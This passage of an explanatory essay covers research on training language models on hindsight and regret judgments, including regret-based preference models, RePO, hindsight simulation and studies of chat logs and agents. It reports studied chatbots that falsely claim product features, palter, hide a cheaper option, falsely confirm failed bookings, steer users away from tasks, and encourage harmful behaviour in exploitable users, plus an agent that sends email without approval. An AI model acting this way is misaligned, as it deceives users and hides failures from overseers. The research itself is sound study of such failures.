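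Someone who always prefers the higher sum will rank winning above playing safe, and playing safe above losing, whatever the prize, so no number of their answers can teach a program whether to take the risk. A program can learn which action is better from someone who always prefers lower regret, because that person will favour the risky action when the prize is 11, even in a clip where it loses, and the safe action when the prize is 9, even over a clip where the risk pays off.

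Knox and colleagues call a preference model *identifiable* if unlimited answers that follow it would let a program recover a reward function with the same optimal behaviour. They prove that the regret model is identifiable and that the summed-reward model can fail in three ways. The gamble illustrates one of them, which arises when people's answers contain no random variation. (With random variation, a program could learn something from how often people chose each clip.)

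The model can also fail when the agent's actions affect how long a task lasts. If each step has a reward of −1, the van should hurry to its destination, but if each step has a reward of +1, it should never arrive. Changing the reward from −1 to +1 adds the same amount to two clips of equal length, so preferences based on their sums stay the same. Finally, if each clip is only one step long, summed reward can't show how much weight a person gives to later rewards. Developers usually treat a language model's whole answer as one such step.

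These proofs assume that raters follow the regret formula exactly, which requires them to already know the best action in every situation. In the ticket example, a rater would have to know that four in five such trips go ahead. Knox and colleagues made the best route in their game hard to find, partly to test the model when people lack this knowledge.

### Teaching people to answer as the formula assumes

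If people's answers don't fit a formula, developers can change the formula or try to change the answers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to change the answers by displaying each clip's summed reward or regret, training people to calculate one of these figures, or only rewording the question. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the target formula.

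| Change | Target formula | Control group | Group with the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the figure | Summed reward | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Displaying the figure | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Summed reward | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Summed reward | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | Summed reward | 54.8% | 65.2% |
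| Rewording the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Rewording the question, in a game with chance | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% |

Displaying the figures worked well but requires the true reward function, which developers don't have for real users. Training people also worked until they had to apply regret in a new game, with spaceships instead of vans. They rated their ability to work out the figure at 4.6 out of 7, compared with 6.0 for people trained on summed reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning regret and then a second game was too tiring.

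People found regret the more convincing standard. In the single-game experiment, those trained on regret rated their agreement with it at 6.3 out of 7, while those trained on summed reward rated theirs at 4.2. Training people to follow summed reward made their answers match the formula better, but the reward functions learned from those answers led to comparatively poor driving. The researchers attribute this to the identifiability problem, in which answers that fit the formula can still leave out information needed to learn the reward function.

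The last row of the table is the most relevant to agents because only that experiment involved luck. The van could enter a tunnel and come out of another at random, which was a good bet far from the destination and a bad one close to it. One group was asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?" and the control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?" The first group's answers matched regret slightly less often than the control group's, though the difference was not statistically significant. A third group, asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?", gave answers that were significantly closer to regret on another measure, but that question was designed to promote a different formula.

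Each group in this experiment had only ten people, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that users will disregard luck if a developer asks them to judge the decision. In the bypass study, too, people who said the outcome shouldn't count still gave lower ratings after a failure. Participants in these experiments may also have been more careful than typical users, because in the earlier experiment on rewording the question, the researchers excluded 33 of 60 people for poor understanding or attention.

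Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting people's preferences about both outcomes and decisions. A program could learn more from both than from either alone. For example, it could learn from preferences about outcomes that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and from preferences about decisions that buying the ticket was a mistake.

### Regret-based Preference Optimization

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, adapted the idea to language models in a method called Regret-based Preference Optimization, or RePO. (*RePO* (2025) describes an unrelated method with the same abbreviation.) It modifies *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a common way to train a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. For each pair, DPO lowers this quantity:

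−log logistic(α log[π(better)/π<sub>ref</sub>(better)] − α log[π(worse)/π<sub>ref</sub>(worse)])

Here π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an answer, and π<sub>ref</sub> is the probability assigned by a copy saved before this training. The constant α sets the scale. Training raises the probability of the better answer and lowers that of the worse one.

RePO also takes account of which model wrote each answer. It divides an answer into steps and gives each step a score:

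score = α × (log[π(step)/π<sub>ref</sub>(step)] − average of log[μ(later step)/π(later step)])

The new symbol, μ, is the probability that the answer's original writer gave to each later step. RePO adds up the scores for each answer and puts the totals into the DPO formula in place of the two α terms. Suppose α is 1, and training has doubled a step's probability from 0.2 to 0.4. DPO counts this as log 2, or 0.69. If the writer gave each later step a probability of 0.5 but the model in training gives it 0.25, RePO subtracts 0.69, which brings the score to 0. If the two probabilities are equal for the later steps, RePO subtracts nothing.

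The link to regret comes from the derivation, where π is the optimal policy. A step has high regret if the optimal policy would rarely take it, or if the writer was likely to continue badly from there. When the writer's probabilities are unavailable, a simplified version assumes the writer chose every word with probability 1.

These experiments used automated judgments rather than people's reports of regret. For general requests, four language models each answered about 16,000 prompts, and GPT-5-mini rated the answers. The paper's abstract calls the resulting comparisons "human preference datasets", but the ratings came from a model. For mathematics, a program checked the solutions and paired correct ones with incorrect ones.

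The table gives results for two small Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Arena-Hard uses a language model to judge answers to general prompts, and GSM8K and MATH are sets of math problems. KTO is an alternative method that learns from labels on single answers and draws on psychological research into how people weigh gains and losses.

| Test | Model size | DPO | KTO | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
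| Arena-Hard | 1.7 billion | 23.4% | 30.4% | 27.1% |
| Arena-Hard | 4 billion | 44.5% | 63.9% | 60.1% |
| GSM8K | 1.7 billion | 77.3% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| GSM8K | 4 billion | 87.9% | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| MATH | 1.7 billion | 53.4% | 54.4% | 54.5% |
| MATH | 4 billion | 56.7% | 67.4% | 65.5% |

RePO beat DPO throughout but lost to KTO in four of the six comparisons, so the improvement over DPO doesn't depend on regret. The mathematics comparison was also not entirely fair, because Kim and colleagues tuned the training settings only for RePO and used a learning rate ten times higher for it. In another of their experiments, DPO scored 63.7% on MATH with the larger model, which would cut RePO's lead from 8.9 points to 1.8. The Arena-Hard results are better evidence, because every method used the same learning rate.

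A further experiment suggests that RePO treats an unfinished solution as worse than a complete one without needing examples, whereas DPO has to learn this. The researchers cut the endings off correct solutions and added pairs in which the complete solution was the better one. The extra pairs raised DPO's GSM8K scores by 5.2 and 3.4 points but hardly changed RePO's, which fits RePO's emphasis on how an answer is likely to continue.

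The experiments don't show whether RePO would help an agent distinguish bad decisions from bad luck. They test language models adding steps to a solution, where the result is always the old text plus the new step. The result of booking a flight also depends on events outside the agent's control, such as whether a client cancels.

### Why behaviour alone can't reveal values

All these methods need an assumption about how people's choices relate to their values, because the choices alone fit more than one explanation. A user who always buys non-refundable tickets may care about saving money and choose well, or may hate wasting money on cancelled trips but badly underestimate how often trips get cancelled. At the extreme, someone who perfectly pursues one set of values behaves exactly like someone with the opposite values who gets every decision wrong, so more observations of the same behaviour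 can't distinguish them.

A *normative assumption* is a premise that favours one explanation of behaviour over another that fits equally well. For example, we might assume that expressions of regret are evidence of people's values. If the user says after a cancellation, "I wish I'd paid for the flexible ticket," this assumption favours the view that they hate waste and misjudge the risk. Most people interpret each other this way, but behaviour can't prove the assumption, because expressing regret is also behaviour. The user might prefer cheap tickets and be saying this to placate an employer.

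The assumption is more useful when words and actions agree. If the user also starts paying for flexible tickets, the simplest explanation is that they meant what they said. But someone may express regret out of politeness, or be talking about the trip rather than the ticket. A rule that listed all such exceptions would be complicated, and the simplest explanation would no longer be obvious. Developers could ask people which expressions of regret are usually sincere, but they would have to trust the answers. They would also need other assumptions about what people value, or they might build an agent that tries only to prevent expressions of regret.

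Knox and colleagues could compare their formulas only because they had told people what everything in the game was worth. An agent's developer has no such values to check against, so a formula that fits users' choices could still misrepresent what they want.

Advantage-based regret could nevertheless help a developer interpret complaints. Suppose two agents each buy a $300 non-refundable ticket, and both trips fall through. One trip had an 80% chance of going ahead, the other 50%. Both users have lost the same amount and may feel equally bad. But the first agent's regret is 0, while the second's is 90, because at 50% the flexible ticket has an expected payoff of 290 and the non-refundable one only 200. A developer who knew these figures could discount the first complaint and train on the second.

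The calculation requires knowing the payoffs, though, and some of them, such as an afternoon wasted on a claim form, may become known only through later reports. The studies of these formulas collected no such reports. People compared clips of a game they had just learned, and GPT-5-mini rated answers without information about how anyone went on to use them. The studies therefore don't show whether the actions with the most advantage-based regret are the ones users regret a day or a year later.

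## Training language models on judgments made after the outcome

A developer who can't wait months for regret labels could simulate what happens after an action and collect a judgment immediately. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this with chatbots that advise shoppers. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, is standard training on human feedback, except that the rater learns how the purchase turned out before judging the advice. It is the closest existing test of training on later judgments, although the models were trained on hindsight ratings, not regret itself.

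### Foresight value and hindsight value

Someone who rates advice before acting on it has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself affects that prediction. Liang and colleagues express this in terms of the user's *utility*, the total reward the user gets from what they do after the conversation:

utility = r(s₀, a₀) + γ × r(s₁, a₁) + γ² × r(s₂, a₂) + …

Here s is the state of the world at each step, a is the user's action, and r is the reward according to the user's preferences. The constant γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less.

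*Foresight value* is the utility the user expects, given what they believe after the conversation. *Hindsight value* is the expected utility according to a separate *world model*, a program that predicts what will happen without taking the conversation as input. Both use the same preferences and account for what the user will later do. They differ only in whether they use the user's beliefs about the world or the world model's predictions.

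In one of the paper's cases, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and wants the cheapest one that has it. Sets A ($1,860) and C ($1,438) have 8K resolution, and the listing for set B ($1,010) doesn't include its resolution. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying an unsuitable set scores −1. Buying a suitable set scores the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid. Suppose B has a 30% chance of being an 8K set and the customer believes whatever the chatbot says.

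| Chatbot's statement about B | Customer buys | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The listing doesn't give its resolution | C | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| It has 8K resolution | B | 1.00 | −0.40 |

The false statement earns the higher rating if the customer rates the chatbot at the end of the conversation, but the lower one if the customer rates it after unpacking the television. In the paper's version of this conversation, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings said B had 8K resolution, while the one trained on hindsight ratings recommended C.

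The world model doesn't have to be accurate for this to work. In the example, it would still favour the honest answer unless it estimated B's chance of being an 8K set at above 87%. More importantly, nothing the chatbot tells the customer can change that estimate, so it gains nothing from exaggerating.

Liang and colleagues also prove that a rater who sees enough of the future will make nearly the same comparisons as one who sees all of it. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, rewards beyond the tenth step could make up 31% of the largest possible total, but rewards beyond the fiftieth could make up less than 0.5%. The proof is less reassuring for irreversible actions, because a user might regret deleting photos only after several years. The simulation would have to cover those years, or the training would treat that regret as negligible.

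### How the training works

Each simulated shopping trip involves three products of the same type. Each product has a price and eight features, and its listing may describe a feature as present or absent or leave it unspecified. The chatbot sees the full listings, but the customer sees at most the prices. The customer needs the product to have one particular feature.

The customer talks to the chatbot and then buys one of the products or none. The world model supplies the outcome, such as whether the television has 8K resolution. The customer learns only about the product they bought under *partial hindsight*, and gets the full information under *oracle hindsight*. A judge then reads accounts of two such trips, to shops with different chatbots, and picks the shop with the more satisfactory service.

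Llama-3.1-70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, played the customer, the world model and the judge. For each of three tasks (shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing an online course), the researchers collected 10,000 of these comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation. The chatbots were much smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. The researchers trained some directly on the comparisons with DPO, and others with a reward model and PPO, an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the chatbot based on the reward model's scores for its new answers.

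The table shows the average true utility of simulated customers who consulted Llama-2-7B, on the scoring system in the television example.

| Training | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | −0.51 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Customers who consulted either chatbot trained on immediate feedback ended up worse off than if they had bought nothing. Yet the PPO version had an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1. It also left customers worse off than the DPO version did, perhaps because PPO gives a model repeated chances to find answers that the judge rates highly.

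When the researchers used the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model as the world model, PPO training still gave a utility of 0.12. This supports the claim that a rough simulation is good enough, but the world model mostly had to work out whether a product had a certain feature, which is much easier than predicting how a professor will react to an email about a teammate.

The researchers also tested the shopping chatbots on unrelated questions. On a set of tests for made-up information, Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 before the extra training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training on hindsight feedback. The benefit of hindsight feedback carried over to other tasks, but it was modest.

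### What immediate feedback taught the chatbots

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), by much the same team, looked more closely at the chatbots trained on immediate feedback. The study took the cheapest product in each of 1,200 shopping scenarios and varied what the chatbot's listing said about the feature the customer wanted. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B told the customer that the product had the feature.

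| Listing | Before training | After training on immediate feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

To check whether the training had made the model worse at reading the listings, the researchers asked it multiple-choice questions about the products and recorded the probability it gave to each answer. These probabilities stayed fairly accurate after training, but what the model told customers depended on them much less than before.

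The training also made *paltering* more harmful. Paltering means using true statements to create a false impression, for example by praising an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Before training, an answer that included paltering lowered the customer's utility by 0.49 on average, after controlling for other misleading techniques. After training, it lowered utility by 0.89. The harm from unsupported claims hardly changed. This matters for hindsight training because a customer may never discover what the chatbot left out, even though they can easily discover a false claim that a television has 8K resolution.

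### The study with real shoppers

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to test two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained with DPO, one on immediate feedback and the other on partial hindsight. Ten people consulted each version in each of 10 shopping scenarios.

Participants received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask about that feature or about prices before deciding whether to buy. The chatbots' answers were written in advance. After deciding, participants rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

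| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret (returned the product) | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Hindsight training barely lowered immediate satisfaction. A developer who collected only immediate ratings would have seen no meaningful difference between the two chatbots, even though the one without hindsight training led to nearly three times the rate of regret. Immediate ratings also seem to have been more informative for the hindsight-trained chatbot, because they correlated with true utility for that chatbot but not for the other. They may be a reasonable way to check a model that hasn't been trained on them.

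The regret measure is narrower than felt regret. Participants hadn't spent their own money and lost nothing by returning the product. The researchers had told them that the feature was an absolute requirement, so a return may show little more than that the product didn't match their instructions. Users also can't undo an agent's irreversible actions the way participants could return a product, so a developer would need some other sign of regret for those actions.

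The study is good evidence that a rating collected after the outcome makes a better training target than one collected before it. It doesn't show that regret makes a better target than other hindsight judgments, because it trained no chatbot on regret. The judge chose the more satisfactory shop, and the study measured regret only in the final test. This fits the earlier decision theory result that asking later can produce the improvement, whichever honest question the developer asks.

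### From shopping advice to agents

Several features of the experiments made hindsight unusually easy to use. Participants saw their outcomes within seconds, and the median participant finished the study in under five minutes. Nobody had time to forget the conversation, come to accept a bad purchase or change their mind about what they wanted. The researchers had fixed the requirements in advance, so the experiments covered regret caused by new information but not by changed values.

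Luck also played little part, because the television either had the feature or didn't, and the chatbot usually had the answer. But in the ticket example, a judge who saw one simulated cancellation might mark down the non-refundable ticket, as people did with the failed bypass operation. Simulating many outcomes for each booking would average out the luck, though Liang and colleagues didn't test this. Real labels lack this advantage because a real user experiences only one outcome.

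The simulated judge is another limitation. The researchers checked it by having 30 people judge each of 10 pairs of conversations, and the majority agreed with the simulated judge every time. That is encouraging, but a perfect score would happen about 11% of the time even if the true rate of agreement were only 80%. The pairs also came from the same shopping task, where most people would agree about what counts as bad service. People would probably disagree more about whether an agent should have sent a blunt email.

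Finally, the chatbots only gave advice and the shopper made the purchase, so a chatbot could do harm only by affecting the shopper's beliefs. An agent can do harm directly, and may also be the user's main source of information about what it did. If an agent deletes some files and reports that it "tidied up" the folder, the user may not notice the loss for months. A simulation could reveal the loss immediately if it used a record of the agent's actions rather than the agent's report.

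Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B are also far weaker than the models behind current agents. Liang and colleagues expect hindsight simulation to improve as models get better at predicting outcomes. But a more capable agent would also be better at earning good ratings in ways the simulation doesn't cover.

### Hiding the better option

Training on hindsight removes the reward for exaggerating the qualities of a product the user then buys, but not necessarily the reward for hiding a better product. Liang and colleagues report one such failure.

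A simulated customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, one for $950 and one for $770, but the customer could not see the prices. The hindsight-trained chatbot told the customer that the $950 model was the only suitable one. The customer bought it, and the racks were adjustable. With partial hindsight, the customer learned nothing about the cheaper model and so had no reason to complain, despite overpaying by $180.

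Oracle hindsight should block this, because the customer would see the $770 model before rating the service. But it requires a complete list of the alternatives, which is easy to produce for three dishwashers but hard for most of an agent's tasks. The developer could at least show the rater every option the agent found. The agent might then learn to search less, so the developer would also need to run a separate search occasionally and compare the results.

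### Talking the user out of acting

Someone who does nothing often gets no evidence that acting would have been better. In the shopping study, people who bought nothing had nothing to return and received no new information before their second rating. So they could not register regret, even if they had missed an ideal product.

If successful buyers in both groups scored about 0.9, the published averages and standard deviations suggest that about a third of the people who consulted the hindsight-trained chatbot bought nothing, compared with about a seventh of the others. Buying nothing is correct when no product is suitable, and the hindsight group had much higher utility overall, so the extra caution probably helped. But if the chatbot had become too cautious, partial hindsight would not have revealed it.

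An experiment on booking trips shows how a model can learn to discourage people when doing so raises its reward. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users. In each round, they treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, then adjusted the model.

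In the booking task, a user asked for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event ticket, and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give low ratings when the model mentioned the error. Within a few rounds, the model began telling users that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it questioned the plan instead, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

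The researchers then used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. They told it explicitly that hiding an error counted as deception. The filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the trained model learned to steer users away from booking instead, and the filter often missed this.

Simulated hindsight would probably prevent the false confirmation, because the simulated user would arrive at the airport without a ticket. It would be much less likely to prevent the discouragement, because a user who stays home never needs the ticket and may be grateful for the weather warning. To catch this, the simulation would have to show the trip the user could have taken, and the rater would have to compare it with staying home. An agent trained on regret labels alone would have the same incentive to discourage the user whenever a task looked difficult.

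### Talking the user round

A model could also affect how the user feels about the result. In hindsight simulation, the judge considers the conversation as well as the outcome. A chatbot might therefore mention, for example, that most people can't tell 8K from 4K, so that the customer minds less on learning that the television is only 4K. Hiding the conversation from the judge would prevent this, but then the judge couldn't distinguish a lie from an honest mistake.

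Ratings given after a user acts can also come too early to reflect the harm. In another task by Williams and colleagues, simulated users asked whether to try something risky for the first time, such as gambling or smoking, and kept rating the model after they had decided. The researchers designed the simulation so that users who took the risk had a good experience and then tended to give higher ratings. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users took the risk. They gave their later ratings before any debts or illness appeared.

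Williams and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic for harmful choices to lead reliably to better ratings. But a first cigarette or bet often seems harmless the next day. A simulation that ran long enough to include later harms, such as gambling debts, would remove the incentive to encourage these choices, as long as it forecast the harms roughly correctly.

Longer simulations wouldn't help if the model changed the user's values. The utility formula uses one fixed set of preferences, so it can't represent a user like Alice, who could stop minding her diet if an assistant soothed her. A developer could have the judge apply the user's original wishes, but that brings back the problems with influenceable reward functions.

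### Finding users who won't complain

Regret labels come from people, and some are easier to satisfy than others. Williams and colleagues tested whether a model would learn to identify which users were easier to satisfy. In a task resembling therapy, simulated users described problems such as gambling or theft. Most gave good ratings to sensible advice, but a minority gave good ratings when the model encouraged the behaviour.

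Even when only 2% of users belonged to this minority, the model learned to encourage them while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The model could also tell users apart by a clue that had nothing to do with character. In a separate test, half the users rewarded encouragement, and the profiles differed only in saying that those users liked red and the others liked blue. The harmful behaviour appeared sooner in this test than when the profiles described some users as gullible.

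Standard tests did not reveal the problem. With 2% of users in the minority, the trained model scored the same as the original model for flattery and toxicity. Adding ordinary safety examples didn't help much, even when they made up 75% of the training data.

A regret target could have the same weakness. Some users rarely report regret, because they are forgiving, don't check what the agent did or blame themselves. An agent could learn to take more care with users who complain. If a single judge provides the simulated hindsight, the model can't find forgiving raters during training, which is an advantage over labels from users. But a judge that imitates each user, including their reluctance to complain, would bring the weakness back. Developers would do better to have the judge apply the same standard of care to everyone.

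These experiments show what training can produce when users reward bad behaviour, but not how often real users do so, because the researchers designed the simulated users to be exploitable. Williams and colleagues cite a study with real people, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, as support. However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious bugs in that study's code. When they corrected one of its experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. Carroll also worked on the manipulation experiments, so the criticism doesn't come from someone hostile to the idea.

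### Later work on delayed outcomes

Interest in longer-term targets has grown since these experiments. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that training should account for people's long-term well-being, including their skills and relationships. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, want companies to offer an optional mode that rewards results such as reduced regret and progress towards users' goals. They accept that this will be difficult. Delayed outcomes are scarce and noisy, and it is hard to tell which of many replies caused them, so developers tend to train on whatever they can measure immediately.

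Researchers have begun to tackle these difficulties separately, though they have scored the results by accuracy, safety, task success or money, not by users' regret. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with the shortage of data by training a simulator on real decisions. They collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers, who judged whether short texts came from a person or an AI, with hints from a language model about what to look for. The simulator learned to predict how people would answer after reading a given hint and was right 71.0% of the time, close to the maximum of 72.9% possible without knowing who was answering.

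The researchers then trained a model to write hints that would lead people to the right answer. The reward is 1 + log q, with a minimum of −5, where q is the simulator's predicted probability that a person will answer correctly. A hint with q = 0.9 gets a reward of 0.89, one with q = 0.5 gets 0.31, and one with q = 0.1 gets −1.30, so the training strongly discourages hints that mislead nearly everyone.

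In a randomised experiment with new participants, people who read these hints were right 63.7% of the time. That was 8 to 12% better than with hints from other training methods, including one that trained on an AI judge's preferences between hints. During the earlier data collection, people were right only 51.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. The experiment is stronger than the shopping study in one respect, because the simulator learned from thousands of real choices. But every text had a known correct answer, whereas a regret simulator would need thousands of user reports about how actions turned out.

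Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reactive Safety*, simulated consequences over a much longer period. Their system predicts a branching series of events that could follow from a piece of advice over days, months or years. It then identifies the groups of people the events would affect, writes feedback from each group's point of view, and revises the advice. The revised answers can also serve as training examples for DPO.

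On 100 prompts whose harms were indirect, the method improved results by more than 20%. On three existing safety tests, its answers won more than 70% of comparisons on average. The detailed comparisons, though, come from revising answers at inference time, not from training. The method's event model also takes the advice as input, so persuasive wording could affect its forecast. Hindsight simulation has an important protection against this, because its world model predicts the outcome without access to the conversation.

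When an agent takes 30 steps and the user regrets the result, a developer also has to find the step that went wrong. *HINT-SD* (2026) partly solves this for agents that use software tools. After a failed task, a model reviews the whole record, identifies the steps that contributed to the failure and suggests corrections. Training then changes the agent's behaviour only at those steps. This worked better than rewarding only the final result or giving feedback on every step. The method depends on the review finding the real cause, which would be harder for regret than for a failed test, because a user who regrets a trip may be unable to say which part they would have booked differently.

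Luck is easier to remove in a simulation. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) has agents run a small business in which decisions about stock affect profits much later. The software can reset the business to a particular morning and run four continuations from there with the same history and the same future random events, so any difference in profit must come from the agent's choices. This gives a developer something close to calculated regret, which real users can't supply.

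Before any training, researchers on the same project added written advice on dealing with wholesalers and allowing for stock shortages. The advice raised the average return by $959 and the share of runs that beat the reference run from 8.3% to 37.5%, which is a useful comparison for anyone planning to train on delayed outcomes.

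## Regret after following AI advice or delegating to AI agents

Most of the training experiments used simulated users. Evidence about regret in ordinary use comes from chat logs, a small experiment with an agent, reports of agents destroying people's files, and research on how people respond when an agent asks for permission.

### Regret in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* is a study of about 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Researchers from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and two other institutions wanted to know how often an AI assistant might leave people with false beliefs, replace their moral judgments with its own, or lead them to act against their values. Transcripts rarely reveal someone's values, so the researchers mainly rated each conversation's *potential* for these harms, from none to severe.

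To protect users' privacy, language models read the conversations. A small Claude model filtered out those with little relevance, such as routine programming, and a larger one rated the 110,233 that remained. On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. Severe potential for false beliefs, the most common severe problem, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and under 1% of those about software.

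The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had already happened. For actions, their classifier needed evidence that the user had done something because of the AI's guidance and that they regretted it, resented it or recognised that it didn't reflect their own judgment or values. "I sent the email you wrote and it backfired" was enough to link the action to the AI, but "I made a terrible decision last week" wasn't, because nothing in it connected the decision to the AI. When the evidence was unclear, the classifier defaulted to "unknown".

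The classifier's instructions excluded technical failures, actions that came before the conversation, and choices that users had weighed for themselves, even if they turned out badly. These exclusions suit a study of autonomy, but they would leave out much of what an agent's developer needs to know. Someone who lost files to a faulty command might regret delegating the task, yet the classifier would probably treat the loss as a technical failure. The classifier also counted regret about relying on the AI at all, which isn't regret about a particular action. A developer using such a classifier to label regret would have to change both rules.

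The classifier found regretted or disowned actions in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. In one group of about 50 cases, users had sent romantic interests, former partners and relatives messages that the AI had drafted or coached. Many regretted it immediately and made comments such as "it wasn't me". The messages often damaged the relationship or made a conflict worse.

The researchers believe the true rate is probably higher, because people who regret a message may never return to tell the chatbot. This is plausible, but because these cases are so rare, even a low error rate in the classifier could inflate the count. If it wrongly flagged one conversation in 10,000, more than half of the 270 would be errors.

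False beliefs were more common, at 0.048% of conversations, but most of these users expressed no regret. Some had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of conspiracy theories that the AI had endorsed and that they still believed. They resemble Bob, the invented user whom a system turns into a conspiracy theorist. A regret target would penalise the AI for the messages to former partners but not for these conversations, where the harm may have been greater.

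### Ratings before and after users act

The same researchers examined 563,612 exchanges that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were positive. The share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms, and this held across subject areas.

The share of thumbs-ups was well below the baseline in conversations where users had already acted on the AI's guidance and regretted it. This is partly circular, because the classifier selected conversations in which users expressed regret, and such users are unlikely to click thumbs-up. But it does show that the same button can record two kinds of rating. For example, a user might rate a message to a former partner on its writing when they receive it, or in hindsight after the former partner has blocked them. Developers could separate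 the two by checking whether the user reported an outcome before clicking.

Waiting for the outcome doesn't help if the user never recognises the problem. Conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs were still rated above the baseline. The researchers also report low ratings where the AI had distorted users' moral judgments, but this result deserves little weight because they couldn't find a genuine example when they tested the classifier for such cases.

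A developer who trained directly on thumbs-up clicks would therefore risk rewarding conversations that could mislead people. Reward models trained on a broader set of judgments may avoid the worst of this. The researchers created 360 prompts likely to draw out harmful deference, such as requests to be told what to do, and generated 32 answers to each. They then used a reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to pick the best. Picking from more answers barely changed the rate of disempowering responses, which suggests that the reward model didn't share the apparent bias of the raw clicks but didn't correct it either.

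The link between risky conversations and high ratings may not be causal. People who seek validation might rate any answer generously, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. Only some users rate anything, and the researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they couldn't check whether someone who gave a thumbs-up later regretted following the advice. The shopping experiment is better evidence that training on immediate ratings leads to regret, because it compared two chatbots on the same tasks. The chat logs are evidence that high ratings and a risk of serious harm occur together in real use.

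### Regret over authority

Pochampally and colleagues studied what happens when an agent not only drafts a message, as a chatbot does, but also sends it. Their 20 students gave OpenClaw five tasks, including the email to the professor. After each task, the students rated it from 1 to 5 on several questions.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
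| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which assignment file to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students objected to the agent sending the email without checking with them, and 18 said they had wanted a preview, although most thought the email was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this *delegation regret*, where the user accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted without explicit approval.

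Pochampally and colleagues expected the assignment check to have the highest stakes, because handing in the wrong file could lower a student's grade. Yet students trusted the agent with it about as much as with finding a deadline. The agent only identified which file to submit, and students could check its answer before acting. The researchers suggest that people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and visible to others, not simply when a lot is at stake. They acknowledge that the two tasks differed in too many ways to show which difference mattered most.

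A milder version appeared in the scheduling task. The agent saved the schedule as a file without mentioning it, and eight students commented on the unexpected file, although the schedule was useful and the file was easy to delete.

The evidence that students minded the lack of approval rather than the quality of the work is weaker than the name suggests. The email task had the lowest success rating, so some of the lost trust may reflect a poorer result. None of the seven rating questions asked about regret, and the researchers inferred it from written comments. No professor read the email, so nothing had gone wrong yet, and the students were objecting on the spot to how the agent had acted.

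The sample was also small and uniform. The students all did the tasks in the same order and used only one agent, in a version that sent emails without a preview. Pochampally and colleagues expect less technical users to want at least as much control, but they didn't test this.

Developers could miss regret about delegating unless they asked users whether they wished the agent had checked with them first. If most users answered like these students, developers wouldn't need a model to predict their regret, because it would be enough to have the agent always show emails before sending them. Predicting regret would become more useful if people got tired of the previews, but a 45-minute session with one email couldn't show whether they would.

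### When agents delete the wrong files

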